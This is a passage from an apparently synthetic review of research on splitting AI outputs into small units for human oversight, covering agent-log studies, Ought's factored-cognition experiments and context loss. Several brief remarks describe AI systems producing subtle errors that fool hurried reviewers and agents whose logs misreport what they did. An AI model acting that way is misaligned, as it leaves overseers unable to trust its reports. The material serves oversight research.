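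η = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

Here s(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the total time allowed. The value is high if people make large improvements early. The researchers gave GPT-4 five example pairs in which one split had a much higher value than the other, along with workers' comments on why. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at splitting each new program, revised it, and chose the most promising version.

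People were poor judges of which split would help them. When programmers looked at two versions without trying to repair either, their majority choice was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 with the examples was right 78.1% of the time. An organiser who picks a split because it looks sensible may also do no better than chance, and a small trial with real workers would be more informative.

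Workers' comments suggest why the good splits helped. One program had separate functions for two special cases, which made it easy to notice that a third was missing. In another program, for a puzzle about doors, one function called a second function on each door in turn. This made it easy to see that the program treated the doors as independent, although they affect each other in the puzzle. A worker who saw only the second function would have found nothing wrong with it.

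GPT-4 could not have done the repairs itself. When it tried to fix its own split programs in a separate test on 120 problems, the share that were fully correct rose only from 18% to 22%. A model can evidently organise material usefully for a person even when it cannot find the mistakes in it. This is encouraging for oversight, because people are needed mainly when a model can't be trusted to find every mistake.

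Two features of the study favoured the workers. They could run tests to see at once whether a change had worked, while a reviewer of a policy report has no such tests. Wen and colleagues also did not use problems designed to contain subtle errors that people tend to overlook. An AI system that had learned to satisfy hurried reviewers would produce such errors.

### Logs from AI agents

Several recent trials test whether people understand the long logs of AI agents better when the logs are split into pieces. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool that divides a coding agent's log into separate events, adds a one-sentence summary to each, and shows every change the agent made to the code. In a trial with twelve computer science students and PhD candidates, half used the tool and half read the ordinary log files.

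The tool barely affected how well people understood what an agent had done. On 14 questions about one run, the median score was 67% with the tool and 64% without it. The tool made more difference when people had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's own program. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with it and 2 of 12 without it, though eight successes in all is limited evidence. In one of the two bug tasks, the log also listed a code change as successful when it wasn't, and the tool's record of actual changes showed the error. Part of the gain therefore came from information that was very hard to find in the log, even if the log was split into smaller pieces.

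*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) observed eight people supervising commercial agents, and the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one travel task, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agents' summaries for the same reason. A small task cut from an agent's log therefore has to include evidence of what the agent did, because a careful worker who sees only the agent's description will approve it even when it is false.

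Structured displays also help people look things up. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a trial in which eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each agent run. With the structured display, their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, and they found the files an agent had produced 74 seconds faster. Yan and colleagues also found that people were faster and more accurate with a structured display than with ordinary logs. Both trials compare a good display with a poor one, and each person could see the whole run.

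Even a single step can be hard to judge, and people who check every step may still disagree about which ones are wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently inspected all 1,373 steps of 50 failed agent runs and had to give evidence for each error they marked. Their agreement score was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### How often should a person check?

Splitting an agent's work over time raises the question of how large the pieces should be. Zhou, Roy and their co-authors worked this out for a person who must end up with a correct result. Suppose the agent has taken n steps since the last check, and each step is right with probability p. A check takes time c. If something is wrong, the person goes back and inspects steps one at a time, at a cost of d each, until they find the first mistake at step m. The agent then redoes everything from step m onwards, at a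 cost of r per step. Leaving out the time needed to explain the correction, and assuming that the second attempt succeeds, the expected cost is

c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)[md + (n − m + 1)r], summed over m from 1 to n.

For a ten-step task where p is 0.9 and c, d and r are each one minute, checking after every step takes 12 minutes on average, checking only at the end takes 8.2, and checking after steps 5 and 10 takes 6.9. If p rises to 0.99, a single check at the end becomes the fastest of the three, at about 2.1 minutes. The best unit size therefore grows as the agent becomes more reliable, at least when only time matters. An action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file, would need its own check however reliable the agent was.

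The researchers tested their full version of this model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks shortened the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

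Each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to think about, but they spent more time on checks overall. Most of the time saved was the agent's, because it had less work to redo. An organiser who pays reviewers by the hour and doesn't mind waiting for the agent might see little benefit.

### Checking single answers

In the recent trial closest to real piecework, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people short answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some answers were easy to check, such as a study's location, while others were harder, such as its main finding. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false answer was a 35% rise in breeding success.

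Irons and colleagues gave one group the full article, a second group only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third group a model's explanation of why the answer was right. The group with three paragraphs worked faster than the group with the full article and judged about as accurately. Irons and colleagues think the full article may still be better for complex answers, and they cite an earlier study in which people with excerpts were faster but more likely to miss important information.

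The group with explanations was fast too, but its members accepted more wrong answers. This was a harsh test because the researchers had told the model to justify whatever answer it received, but it is realistic for oversight, where the explanation may come from the system under review. An explanation reduces a worker's reading, as a short passage from the source does, but it also tells them what to conclude.

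Picking out the claims also takes work. In the checking procedure for *DEER*, human evaluators first extract the claims in a report and decide which ones need evidence. That evidence may be in the same sentence, in another section or missing. The evaluators must do this step before anyone judges the claims, and they need access to the whole report to do it.

### Small decisions before the work begins

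Non-experts can also answer small questions before an AI system starts work, so that there is less to correct later. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried this with website planning in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A model divides the plan into a tree of topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. The user can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The model then adjusts the remaining questions to fit the answers so far.

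The paper's main result is that its method produced plans that matched the user's wishes 54% better than plans from an ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model simulated the users, and the ordinary conversation did unusually badly. Google's coding tool did better than the conversation without asking any questions, and the method beat that tool by 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method beat the equivalent tool by less than 4%. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the plans improved as this person answered more questions, but there was no comparison with another method.

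A further test with simulated users compared multiple-choice questions alone with a version that also carried earlier answers forward and used a small model to manage the tree. For the section of the plan on core functions, the questions alone raised the score by 4.7%, while the fuller version raised it by 11.7%. Passing information between tasks seems to have mattered at least as much as making each task easier.

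### Where the gains come from

These studies all report some benefit from smaller pieces, but the benefit has different causes.

| Study | Could one worker see the whole job? | What decided the cuts? | Likely main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, one step at a time | The researchers | Easier steps |
| Wu and colleagues | No | A fixed rule | A model did the other units |
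| Wen and colleagues | Yes | A model with examples of good splits | The model's choice of cuts |
| *AgentStepper* | Yes | The agent's own events | Clearer and fuller information |
| Zhou and colleagues, on checking agents | Yes | A formula | Less work for the agent to redo |
| Irons and colleagues, with three paragraphs | No | A search program | Less to read |

Almost all the evidence that splitting work into pieces makes it easier on its own comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their tasks used receipts and short recordings, and two of the three took people longer when split. By contrast, the rule-based splits in the programming study gave people simpler pieces but little benefit. Simplicity probably helps more when the hard part is keeping track of many items than when it is understanding how the parts fit together.

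Splitting the work can save time, but often for somebody other than the reviewers. In the book project a model did most of the work, and with intermediate checks the agent did less of it. When people do everything, total labour is likely to rise. The climate report from the previous section is about as long as one of OpenAI's books. If a worker took two and a half minutes to read a page and one and a half to judge it, one pass over 200 pages would take 13 hours, about the same as a single careful reader. Giving each page to three workers would take 40 hours, not counting the time needed to consult sources or combine the answers. The official would get a faster and perhaps more careful verdict, but it would not cost less.

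In the most impressive result, non-experts caught up with experts because a model helped them. But that help makes workers depend on a model to show them the right things, which is a problem that splitting was supposed to reduce. In the programming study, an automatic check could confirm that a split program behaved like the original, but nobody has an equivalent check for a model that divides a policy report into claims.

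Larger tests are missing. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no published work on how people could keep up with the amount of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. In the trials above, one person mostly got one program, one agent run or a handful of answers. In most of them that person could look at everything, so the gains don't show what happens when a group of strangers has to produce an answer that none of them can see in full.

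## Can people solve a problem when each sees only part of it?

In factored cognition, no one person may do a large share of the work or see the whole problem, so a group can't match its best member by giving that person the whole job. In 2018 Ought tried this with people and no AI, in two series of experiments named after the web apps the participants used. In Mosaic, participants split a question into a tree of smaller questions. In Relay, they took turns working on a programming puzzle.

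Earlier, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person worked through a whole tree of questions alone. That person remembered what the other questions were about, so the trials couldn't measure how much harder it is to split a problem among isolated people. In July 2018, Ought planned to measure this by bringing in several people who really were isolated from one another (Ought, 2018).

| | Mosaic | Relay |
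|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly SAT reading questions | Mathematical programming puzzles |
| What one person saw | One question and the text sent with it | The puzzle and all earlier notes and code |
| Usual limit | 90 seconds per question | 10 minutes per turn |
| Participants | 7 to 10 in each of seven sessions | About 100 |
| Total time | About 50 hours, including discussion | About 48 hours |
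| Estimated time for one person alone | 5 to 10 minutes | 20 to 90 minutes |
| Problems solved | A few | 4 of 40 |

### Mosaic

Each Mosaic participant worked on one page at a time, called a "workspace", which contained a single question. They could answer the question or write subquestions for other people to answer first. Most questions were about short passages and came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university admissions exam. To work out why an author mentions a storm, for example, a participant might ask what happens before the storm and what changes after it, then use the two replies to choose an answer.

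Ought had expected a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than it looked, so the developers wrote a scheduler. It kept two people from working in the same workspace and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them. Each workspace had a time budget, and a participant could give some of it to a subquestion.

The seven sessions lasted an hour each, with participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety research organisation) and similar places. They finished only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, which is at least 6 times as long and possibly 24 times or more. It is unclear whether those hours are elapsed time or the participants' combined working time. If they are elapsed time and several people were working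 at once, the extra labour was even greater.

Some of the delay came from inexperience. For instance, participants hadn't agreed whether to use up a time budget or return what they didn't need. Ought had also asked people in its early internal trials to limit certain actions, such as opening linked pieces of text. It later dropped these rules and let participants do anything the app allowed.

Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but thought the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

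### Limiting time or limiting information

A 90-second limit forces people to split their work, because nobody has time to answer the main question alone. But it also made participants frantic, and Ought came to think this might be making the problems harder than necessary. Splitting a question well takes thought, and 90 seconds leaves little time for it.

Ought came to prefer limiting the text going into and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters, or about 70 words. A participant can then think for as long as they like but can't read a whole passage. The most recent of the seven sessions had no time limit. In a different experiment the following year, Ought let judges read at most 650 characters, so they could never see the whole music review they were asked about.

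An experiment that limits time tests whether many short contributions can add up to a solution, which matters to an organiser who pays by the minute or a developer who wants thousands of cheap examples to train a model on. An experiment that limits information tests whether people can manage without seeing the whole, which is closer to the main idea of factored cognition. For example, a reviewer who has a whole afternoon to check one page of the climate report has plenty of time but little information.

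### Oracles

To address the slow pace, Ought added participants it called oracles, who have all the background information and no limits, and who answer some of the subquestions directly. Researchers learn little from watching people split a subquestion that they could clearly answer that way. An oracle can answer it instead, while everyone else works on the branches of the tree where splitting might fail.

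Experimenters can save a lot of work by having an oracle answer the branches they guess are easy. But if isolated people could not have answered one of those subquestions, the method will look better than it is. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) suggests guarding against this by letting an adversary choose the branches that people have to work through. The adversary wins by finding one where splitting doesn't work.

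### Lasting teams

Ought also wanted mostly the same people to come back each time, so that they could get better at splitting questions and improve their strategies together. Some experimental evidence supports keeping teams together. In *Huddler* (2016), Salehi, McCabe and colleagues had teams of three or four Mechanical Turk workers write five short advertisements, with ten minutes for each. They kept some teams together and reshuffled the others after every advertisement, then ran the advertisements on Google and counted clicks. The two groups did about equally well on the first three advertisements. On the fourth, the stable teams' click rate was 0.9%, against 0.5% for the reshuffled teams, and on the fifth it was about twice the reshuffled teams' rate.

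These teams could talk freely, however, and every member saw the whole task. Salehi and colleagues chose advertisements because the work was hard to divide. When they tried a set of forty puzzles, the workers took ten each, so the puzzles could not be used to study teamwork. The experiment shows that people who work closely together improve as they get to know each other. People who only exchange 400-character messages may have much less to learn about each other, although they could still learn shared habits, such as how to word a subquestion.

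### Relay

Relay ran from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and the code, and so on until somebody reached the right answer, which the website could confirm.

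The two accounts of the experiment give slightly different totals. Ought's update from the end of 2018 reports 98 users and about 47 hours of work, while a later write-up gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours. Both give 40 puzzles, four of which were solved.

Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because many chains stopped before a single person could have been expected to finish. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The update reports 281 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per puzzle. But fifteen puzzles had fewer than five turns, so players spent at most 40 minutes on each.

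Some chains worked well. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and had the right answer after three turns. Another puzzle, A Scoop of Blancmange, counts as unsolved after 13 turns, although the answer was off by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain had 41 players. Their puzzle was about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program had to keep track of which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of combined work. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the code, and ten minutes was barely enough for that. The Relay players could see the original mistake, unlike the labellers higher up the tree in OpenAI's book project.

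Players' progress depended a lot on what earlier players had left them. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job to do. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

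Players found several ways to help the next person:

- They spent part of their turn tidying the notes and restating the problem more simply.
- They marked which notes mattered and crossed out the ones that later players could skip.
- They kept a list of tasks, showing which were ready to start and which were still too vague.
- They wrote tests for the parts of a program, so that a later player didn't have to trust a stranger's code.

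The 41-person chain might have succeeded if someone had worked out a much smaller version of the puzzle by hand and compared the answer with the program's output. The other habits all supply missing context, but they take time away from solving the problem.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

Neither series included a controlled comparison with people working alone. The solo times are estimates, so the experiments can't show precisely how much time splitting the work adds.

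Relay's failures also have several possible causes. The players varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. Many played only a few turns, although people usually needed several attempts before they learned to set up the next player rather than make as much progress as they could. An experienced team might have done far better. Every player could also see the full puzzle and all the earlier work, so the experiment mainly tested how well people hand over a job in short turns.

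Mosaic came closer to real isolation, but its participants weren't typical workers. Ought's head, Andreas Stuhlmüller, said the early experiments used people who already knew the research behind them, and that Ought planned to move on to paid contractors. Ordinary workers might have found the format harder. Most questions were also unfinished when the hour ended, so the results give little evidence about whether the answers would have been right.

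A failure on this scale is also weaker evidence than a success would have been. If ten isolated people had solved a problem far beyond any one of them, that would have strongly supported factored cognition. But the theory relies on very large trees, so it doesn't predict that ten people can do this in an hour. Ought called both series exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against the idea.

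Ought's team concluded that any interesting task would need "extremely large trees" of subquestions, and in March 2019 it switched from producing answers in pieces to checking proposed answers in pieces. Evans describes one of the later tests, on arguments about film reviews, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, but the trees still grew. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a final answer.

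Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing. Many of their strategies suited only that game's rules, so Ought decided to have its own staff design strategies instead. This is a step towards the overseer's manual that Saunders described.

### When the plan has to change

A manual or a fixed plan can be too rigid. Much crowd work follows a workflow, such as Find-Fix-Verify, that sets out the tasks, their order and the handovers before anyone starts. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that workflows constrain complex work. Kim and Robert (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Coordination*, cite the study as evidence that planning everything in advance is less useful when the requirements are unknown or keep changing.

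1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a page of readers' notes, describes how workers may see a better option but be unable to act on it because the plan leaves no room for it. Each step is designed for one person to finish alone, which encourages people to think about their own step and not about the final product. Other notes on 1Cademy add that if one person drops out, everyone later in the sequence has to wait for a replacement, and that an early decision can turn out to be incompatible with a later step. According to the notes, teams organised by role cope better because their members work at the same time and can talk to each other. The notes contain no figures, so they are more useful as an explanation than as evidence.

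A failed pilot described in *Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave teams of skilled freelancers a fixed workflow for open-ended projects, and the teams kept failing because nobody could break the projects down completely in advance. The researchers then built software for "flash organisations", which are temporary organisations of freelancers with roles, teams and managers. Any member can copy the current plan, add a task or role to the copy, and send it to the person one level up. If that person accepts the change, the software updates the plan and hires anyone needed, typically in about 14 minutes.

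Three people from outside the research team used this system to run their own projects. They produced an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital, a storytelling card game, and a website for planning company workshops. Each project met its goal within six weeks, and expert reviewers rated the quality acceptable. In total, the projects took 93 freelancers 3,261 hours across 639 tasks and cost about $89,000.

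The members changed their plans 566 times. For example, after users tried the ambulance app, the team had to redesign it for severe injuries and added 15 tasks. The leaders of the card game hired twelve poets to write a short verse for each card, then realised they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to revise the whole set. A reviewer who looked at one card at a time might have approved every verse without noticing the inconsistent tone.

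Ordinary workers had less influence than the word "self-organising" might suggest. Team leads proposed 68% of the changes. The paper's text attributes 22% to workers and 9% to the projects' leaders, but its figures for the separate projects add up to 9% for workers and 22% for the leaders. On those figures, workers proposed no changes in the ambulance project, which had more changes than the other two together. Some workers also complained that so much flexibility undermined careful planning.

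Valentine and colleagues had no control group, because they only wanted to show that such organisations can do complex work. An earlier experiment compared fixed workflows with self-management. Twenty-two freelancers, in six teams, worked from a sketch to build a small web app for planning parties. Three teams followed a detailed workflow and three organised themselves. All six produced acceptable apps, but the teams with a workflow needed 13 hours of work on average, compared with nearly 24 for the self-managed teams. The self-managed teams also tested and revised their designs less, and their members sometimes made up work while waiting for a colleague.

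The experiment was small, with only three teams on each side, but its result is consistent with the pilot's failure. Designing a simple app follows a familiar sequence, so a planner can write down good steps beforehand. A fixed plan probably suits the parts of a review that are the same every time, such as checking whether each citation supports its sentence. It works much less well for an investigation, because what reviewers find on one page can change what they need to ask about the others.

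Mechanical Novel, described by Kim and Robert, is one option between a fixed plan and a full organisation. Online workers write a story together by choosing a broad goal for improving the draft, splitting that goal into small edits, then looking at the result and choosing a new goal. Each edit stays small, but someone regularly considers the whole story. In a field experiment, this process produced better stories than a workflow in which workers only improved the text in repeated rounds.

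Flash organisations keep fewer of the advantages that small units have for oversight. Their members were specialists, the median task took three hours, and everyone could see the schedule and discuss the project. They show what strangers can achieve when they share a view of the job, but not whether isolated non-experts can do the same. Suppose one reviewer of the climate report finds that chapter 4 assumes a different carbon price from the summary. Someone who knows enough about the whole report to see why the difference matters then has to ask the other reviewers which price their chapters assume.

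## How much context does a unit lose, and how can it be supplied?

OpenAI's book-summarising model misinterpreted a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and earlier summaries, and it wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of their method, because the model writes each summary without having read the rest of the book.

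A careful person with the same passage could make the same mistake. Context loss is a measure of how far the missing material would change such a person's mind. Take a statement S, a unit u, and the rest of the material r. Then

context loss = |P(S | u, r) − P(S | u)|

where P(S | u) is the probability that a careful reader gives to S after seeing only the unit, and P(S | u, r) is the probability they give after seeing everything. Someone with only the passage might think a marriage proposal 80% likely, and someone who had read the chapter might think it 1% likely. The context loss would then be 79 percentage points. For a vaguer statement, such as that one character makes a request of another, it would be close to zero. The loss therefore depends on what the organiser asks as well as on where the cuts fall.

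Hiring more workers does not reduce context loss, because ten careful people reading the same passage will tend to misread it in the same way. If the passages come from ordinary books and the readers are well calibrated, their errors cancel out on average. For example, a request for someone's hand will turn out to be a marriage proposal about as often as readers expect. Errors can't be relied on to cancel out when an AI system has learned to write passages that look fine in isolation.

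### Five causes

A unit can lose context in several ways, and they need different remedies.

- An unclear reference. A claim that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships does not identify the winner. Adding the name Ann Jansson may not be enough, as Gunjal and Durrett (2024) point out in *Molecular Facts*. If the claim is about a Swedish footballer, a checker might wrongly confirm it with evidence about someone else of that name.
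- Evidence elsewhere that cancels the unit. In Barbara D'Amato's story *Hard Feelings*, a police officer recalls that a man in a burning apartment was still warm, which suggests that the officer and his partner left him to die. The partner later shows that the officer had just been handling snow, so a dead man's skin would have felt warm to him.
- Something missing that only the whole reveals. One of the OpenAI model's summaries of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Checking each sentence of that summary against the book would not expose the gap.
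- Meaning spread thinly over many units, such as a slight bias on every page of the climate report.
- Words that different workers understand differently. One reviewer of the climate report may take "cost" to mean cost to the government, while another takes it to mean cost to society. Their answers will look comparable when they aren't.

### The price of reading everything

Giving every worker the whole job would supply the missing context but greatly increase the reading time. A book in OpenAI's project took about 12 hours to read and had about 200 passages. If 200 workers each handled one passage but read the whole book first, they would spend 2,400 hours reading before judging anything. If each read only their own passage, at 2.5 minutes each, the total would be about 8 hours. Every extra minute of context per passage adds more than three hours to that total.

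Eight hours is probably too low an estimate for a group of strangers. Wu and colleagues measured reading times on the opening passages of books, and a labeller usually did all of a book's opening passages in a row, so they knew the characters by the fifth passage. Giving neighbouring units to one person is an easy way to supply context, though that person still won't know what happens later.

### Summaries of earlier parts

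In the OpenAI project, the model had room for about ten summaries of earlier passages alongside each new passage. In early tests, these summaries helped the model predict what labellers would write. Adding the earlier text itself worked less well, because the model could not take in enough of it to be useful. A person with a few minutes per passage could not read enough of it either.

Running summaries can explain who "she" is, and they can pass on a fact from chapter 2 that changes the meaning of chapter 9. They can't carry later facts back to earlier chapters, and they can pass on a wrong guess as if it were a fact. As a partial safeguard, labellers had instructions to mark anything uncertain in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]". A summary that the man asks for her hand "[maybe to dance]" would at least have shown the next reader that this was a guess.

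### Context trees

In a context tree, information moves both up and down the tree. Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, used one to find the most important scenes in a film and a short story without any worker having to see the whole work. The short story, *Hard Feelings*, has scattered clues whose importance becomes clear only at the end.

On the way up, four workers each read the same group of four consecutive pieces of the story and summarise it. At the next level, workers vote for the best summary of each group and combine the winning summaries from three groups into a broader one. This repeats until one summary covers the whole story. Workers also pick the most representative original piece from each group and pass it up, so that people higher in the tree see some of the actual text. Everyone must use a fixed name for each main character, because summaries are hard to combine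 when one worker uses a first name and another a surname.

Working down from the overall summary, new workers rate how important each part is. A worker sees the overall summary and the summaries that lead from it to that part, describes the most important event in each subpart, and rates that event from 1 to 7. Writing the description forces the worker to read the summary first.

Ratings then need adjusting, because people tend to overrate whatever part they have spent time on. The highest-rated subpart gets the same score as the part it belongs to, and the others get proportionally less, so an exciting scene in an unimportant subplot can't score higher than the main plot. For example, if a part has a score of 0.5 and a worker rates its three subparts 3, 3 and 6, the subparts get scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

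Verroios and Bernstein compared four conditions. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw only four consecutive pieces, some saw the same pieces plus the tree's overall summary, some used the full tree, and some read the whole story or watched the whole film. Four experienced freelancers, who also read or watched the whole work, provided the reference ranking.

| | Film (104 minutes, 30 scenes) | Story (4,193 words, 29 pieces) |
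|---|---|---|
| Gain in precision from the tree over isolated pieces | 200 to 300% for short lists of top scenes, 50 to 100% for longer ones | About 50% for most list lengths |
| Tree compared with people who saw everything | Very close for lists of five or more | Within 5 points for lists of eight or more |
| Cost of isolated pieces | $60 | $22 |
| Cost of the tree | $210 | $70 |
| Cost of people who saw everything | $80 | $40 |

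Precision here is the share of a method's top scenes that were also among the freelancers' top scenes. For the story, the overall summary alone did about as well as the full tree when workers chose six pieces. For the film, the summary alone did clearly worse, probably because a short summary has to leave out much more of a film's plot.

The tree cost more than twice as much as paying people to watch the film. This isn't just a result of the prices in the experiment. Suppose there are n pieces, each takes T minutes to read, r workers handle each piece, and each summary combines b items. Verroios and Bernstein estimate the total work as

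2Trn + 3Tr(n − 1)/(b − 1).

If r people read everything, they need only Trn minutes. A large tree therefore takes more than twice as much labour, whatever b is. Its advantage is that many people can work at once and no one has to spend 12 hours on a book. An official with four reviewers and a fortnight should probably have them read the whole climate report.

The same researchers also tested whether a tree could recover a pattern too spread out for any one worker to see. They hid a picture of a tennis player in a grid of 462,400 words. Related words such as "horse", "dog" and "cat" formed letters and numbers, and sequences of those formed the picture. After the upward pass, most of the player's torso and racket were missing. Workers then used the rough picture to reconsider the pieces below, and the torso and racket became much clearer. The result is encouraging for thinly spread meaning,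 but each worker contributed a mark in a fixed position, which survives being combined, and a faint tone of resentment can't be recorded that way.

### Grouping related documents

In an investigation, the document that explains a strange name could be anywhere in the file, so neighbouring pages are not always the most useful context. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018) therefore grouped documents that mentioned the same people or places into "context slices". In the first step, each slice was limited to 600 words, or about two minutes of reading. Workers also saw a short list of facts about the case.

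The work had five steps: picking out relevant documents, extracting facts, sorting them by suspect or location, comparing the candidates, and writing up a conclusion. In an early trial, workers organised the facts in free-form diagrams, which later workers struggled to understand. The final version used fixed labels, such as "means", "motive" and "opportunity" for a murder, which made workers less likely to mean different things.

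Groups of workers solved an easy mystery that had three documents and a moderate one that had nine. On a harder one, 135 workers had to find the target of a planned bombing from 13 documents. Grouping helped them connect a report of a fire at a carpet shop with a report that police had found explosives there. But nobody extracted the fact that one of the plotters worked at the target, the New York Stock Exchange. In the final comparison, the exchange lost by one vote to the New Jersey town where the plotters had stored the bomb.

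In *Dropping the Baton?*, a follow-up study with 325 workers, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) varied how much each worker saw. They used a version of the hard mystery with ten relevant documents and five misleading ones.

| What one worker saw | Relevant documents kept, of 10 | Misleading documents kept, of 5 | Facts then extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Three related documents | 9 | 1 or 3 | 12 |
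| All documents | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The paper gives both figures for misleading documents in the middle row. Three is more likely because workers at the next step received 12 documents.

Workers who saw one document at a time tended to miss those that referred to the plotters by false names, because another document explained the names. More context fixed this but led workers to see connections that weren't there. One worker linked a phone call from the Netherlands to some Dutch passports that were part of a different crime. Workers also put in less effort when they had more context. They had to explain each relevance rating, and those who saw one document at a time gave one careless explanation in total, compared with 30 from those who saw all 15 documents.

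The best amount of context also depended on the task. Workers extracted facts best from small slices, and many struggled with even one 400-word report. They compared possible targets better when they saw several side by side, because they could rule out the implausible ones. No group found the stock exchange. The researchers ran each slice size only once, and only three workers saw all the documents at the first step, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of error than about exact slice sizes.

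Context from other workers can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues supplied a correct profile of the target, the worker who wrote the conclusion connected all six key facts. When earlier workers built the profile from single documents, the conclusion contained only one of those facts. Most workers assumed that whatever they received was correct, while expert analysts usually go back to the raw material.

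### An overview of the job

An overview takes little work, since the organiser can write one page and show it to everyone. In the context-tree experiment, an overall summary provided nearly enough context for a short story. For the climate report, an overview could define "cost", state the carbon price that every chapter should use, and list the policies being compared.

However, workers might not use the overview. In the 2019 mystery study, one document named a plotter who was on the list of known facts, but most of the workers who rated it marked it irrelevant. Another worker accepted a location because of a bomb on 26 April, although the instructions gave 30 April as the date of the attack. Asking workers to apply the overview, as Verroios and Bernstein did when they asked for the most important event, is safer than just displaying it.

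An overview can also include the question the whole job is meant to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this with questions about books and film scripts. Their model's ordinary summaries, written without the question, correctly answered 10 of 100 questions. When they added the question at every step of the tree, the final text correctly answered 29. A question may be about a detail that looks too minor to include in an ordinary summary. The numbers are rough because the researchers judged the answers themselves and some questions seemed to belong to the wrong book. The model also has to go through the whole book again for each new question.

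### Links back to the source

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked people to rewrite single Wikipedia sentences in *Decontextualization*. Early annotators reported needing the full article for only 10 to 20% of the sentences. The article's title was crucial, and section headings often helped. An organiser could therefore attach the title, the headings and the surrounding paragraph to every sentence, and link to the full article for workers who need more context.

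Links also help show where a wrong conclusion came from. In *CrowdTrace*, Li, Belghith and colleagues (2020) built a tool that lets an analyst trace a group's conclusion back through the small tasks behind it. They report that user study participants could use it to audit and improve the analysis effectively.

Workers follow a link to the source only if they suspect a problem. A reader who is sure that "her hand" means marriage has no reason to open the rest of the chapter, just as judges in Ought's film-review experiments could misread a quotation without realising it. Links work best for references that are obviously unclear, such as a "she" with no name. Requiring workers to check the source occasionally would catch some of the references that seem clear but are misread.

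### Rewriting claims to stand alone

An organiser can build context into a claim instead of sending it separately. Choi and colleagues define a valid rewrite as a sentence that makes sense by itself and is true under the same conditions as the original was in context. For example, "Their best result" becomes "Croatia's best result in the World Cup".

About 60% of the 11,290 sentences in their training set could be edited to stand alone, 31% already stood alone, and annotators judged that 9% could not be rewritten with small changes. These figures are probably optimistic for other material. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its sentences are easier to separate than those in news or fiction, and they left out plot summaries. Articles on medicine and mathematics were harder than those on popular subjects.

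People also disagreed about what "stand alone" meant. The researchers' agreement score among themselves was 0.51 on whether a sentence could be rewritten at all, and the annotators' was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a check of 100 of the annotators' results, 89% had the right content. Annotators took four minutes per sentence on average, so if the climate report has 5,000 sentences, rewriting them by hand would take over 330 hours. A model would almost certainly do it instead.

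This gives the model a great deal of influence over what workers see. The mistake about *Pride and Prejudice* would be hard for a worker to catch, because "he asks for her hand in marriage" is clear and complete without context and gives no sign that the original was ambiguous. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, in which a model identifies the ambiguous parts of a sentence and finds the passages that resolve them before rewriting it. Showing workers those passages would let them check the rewrite.

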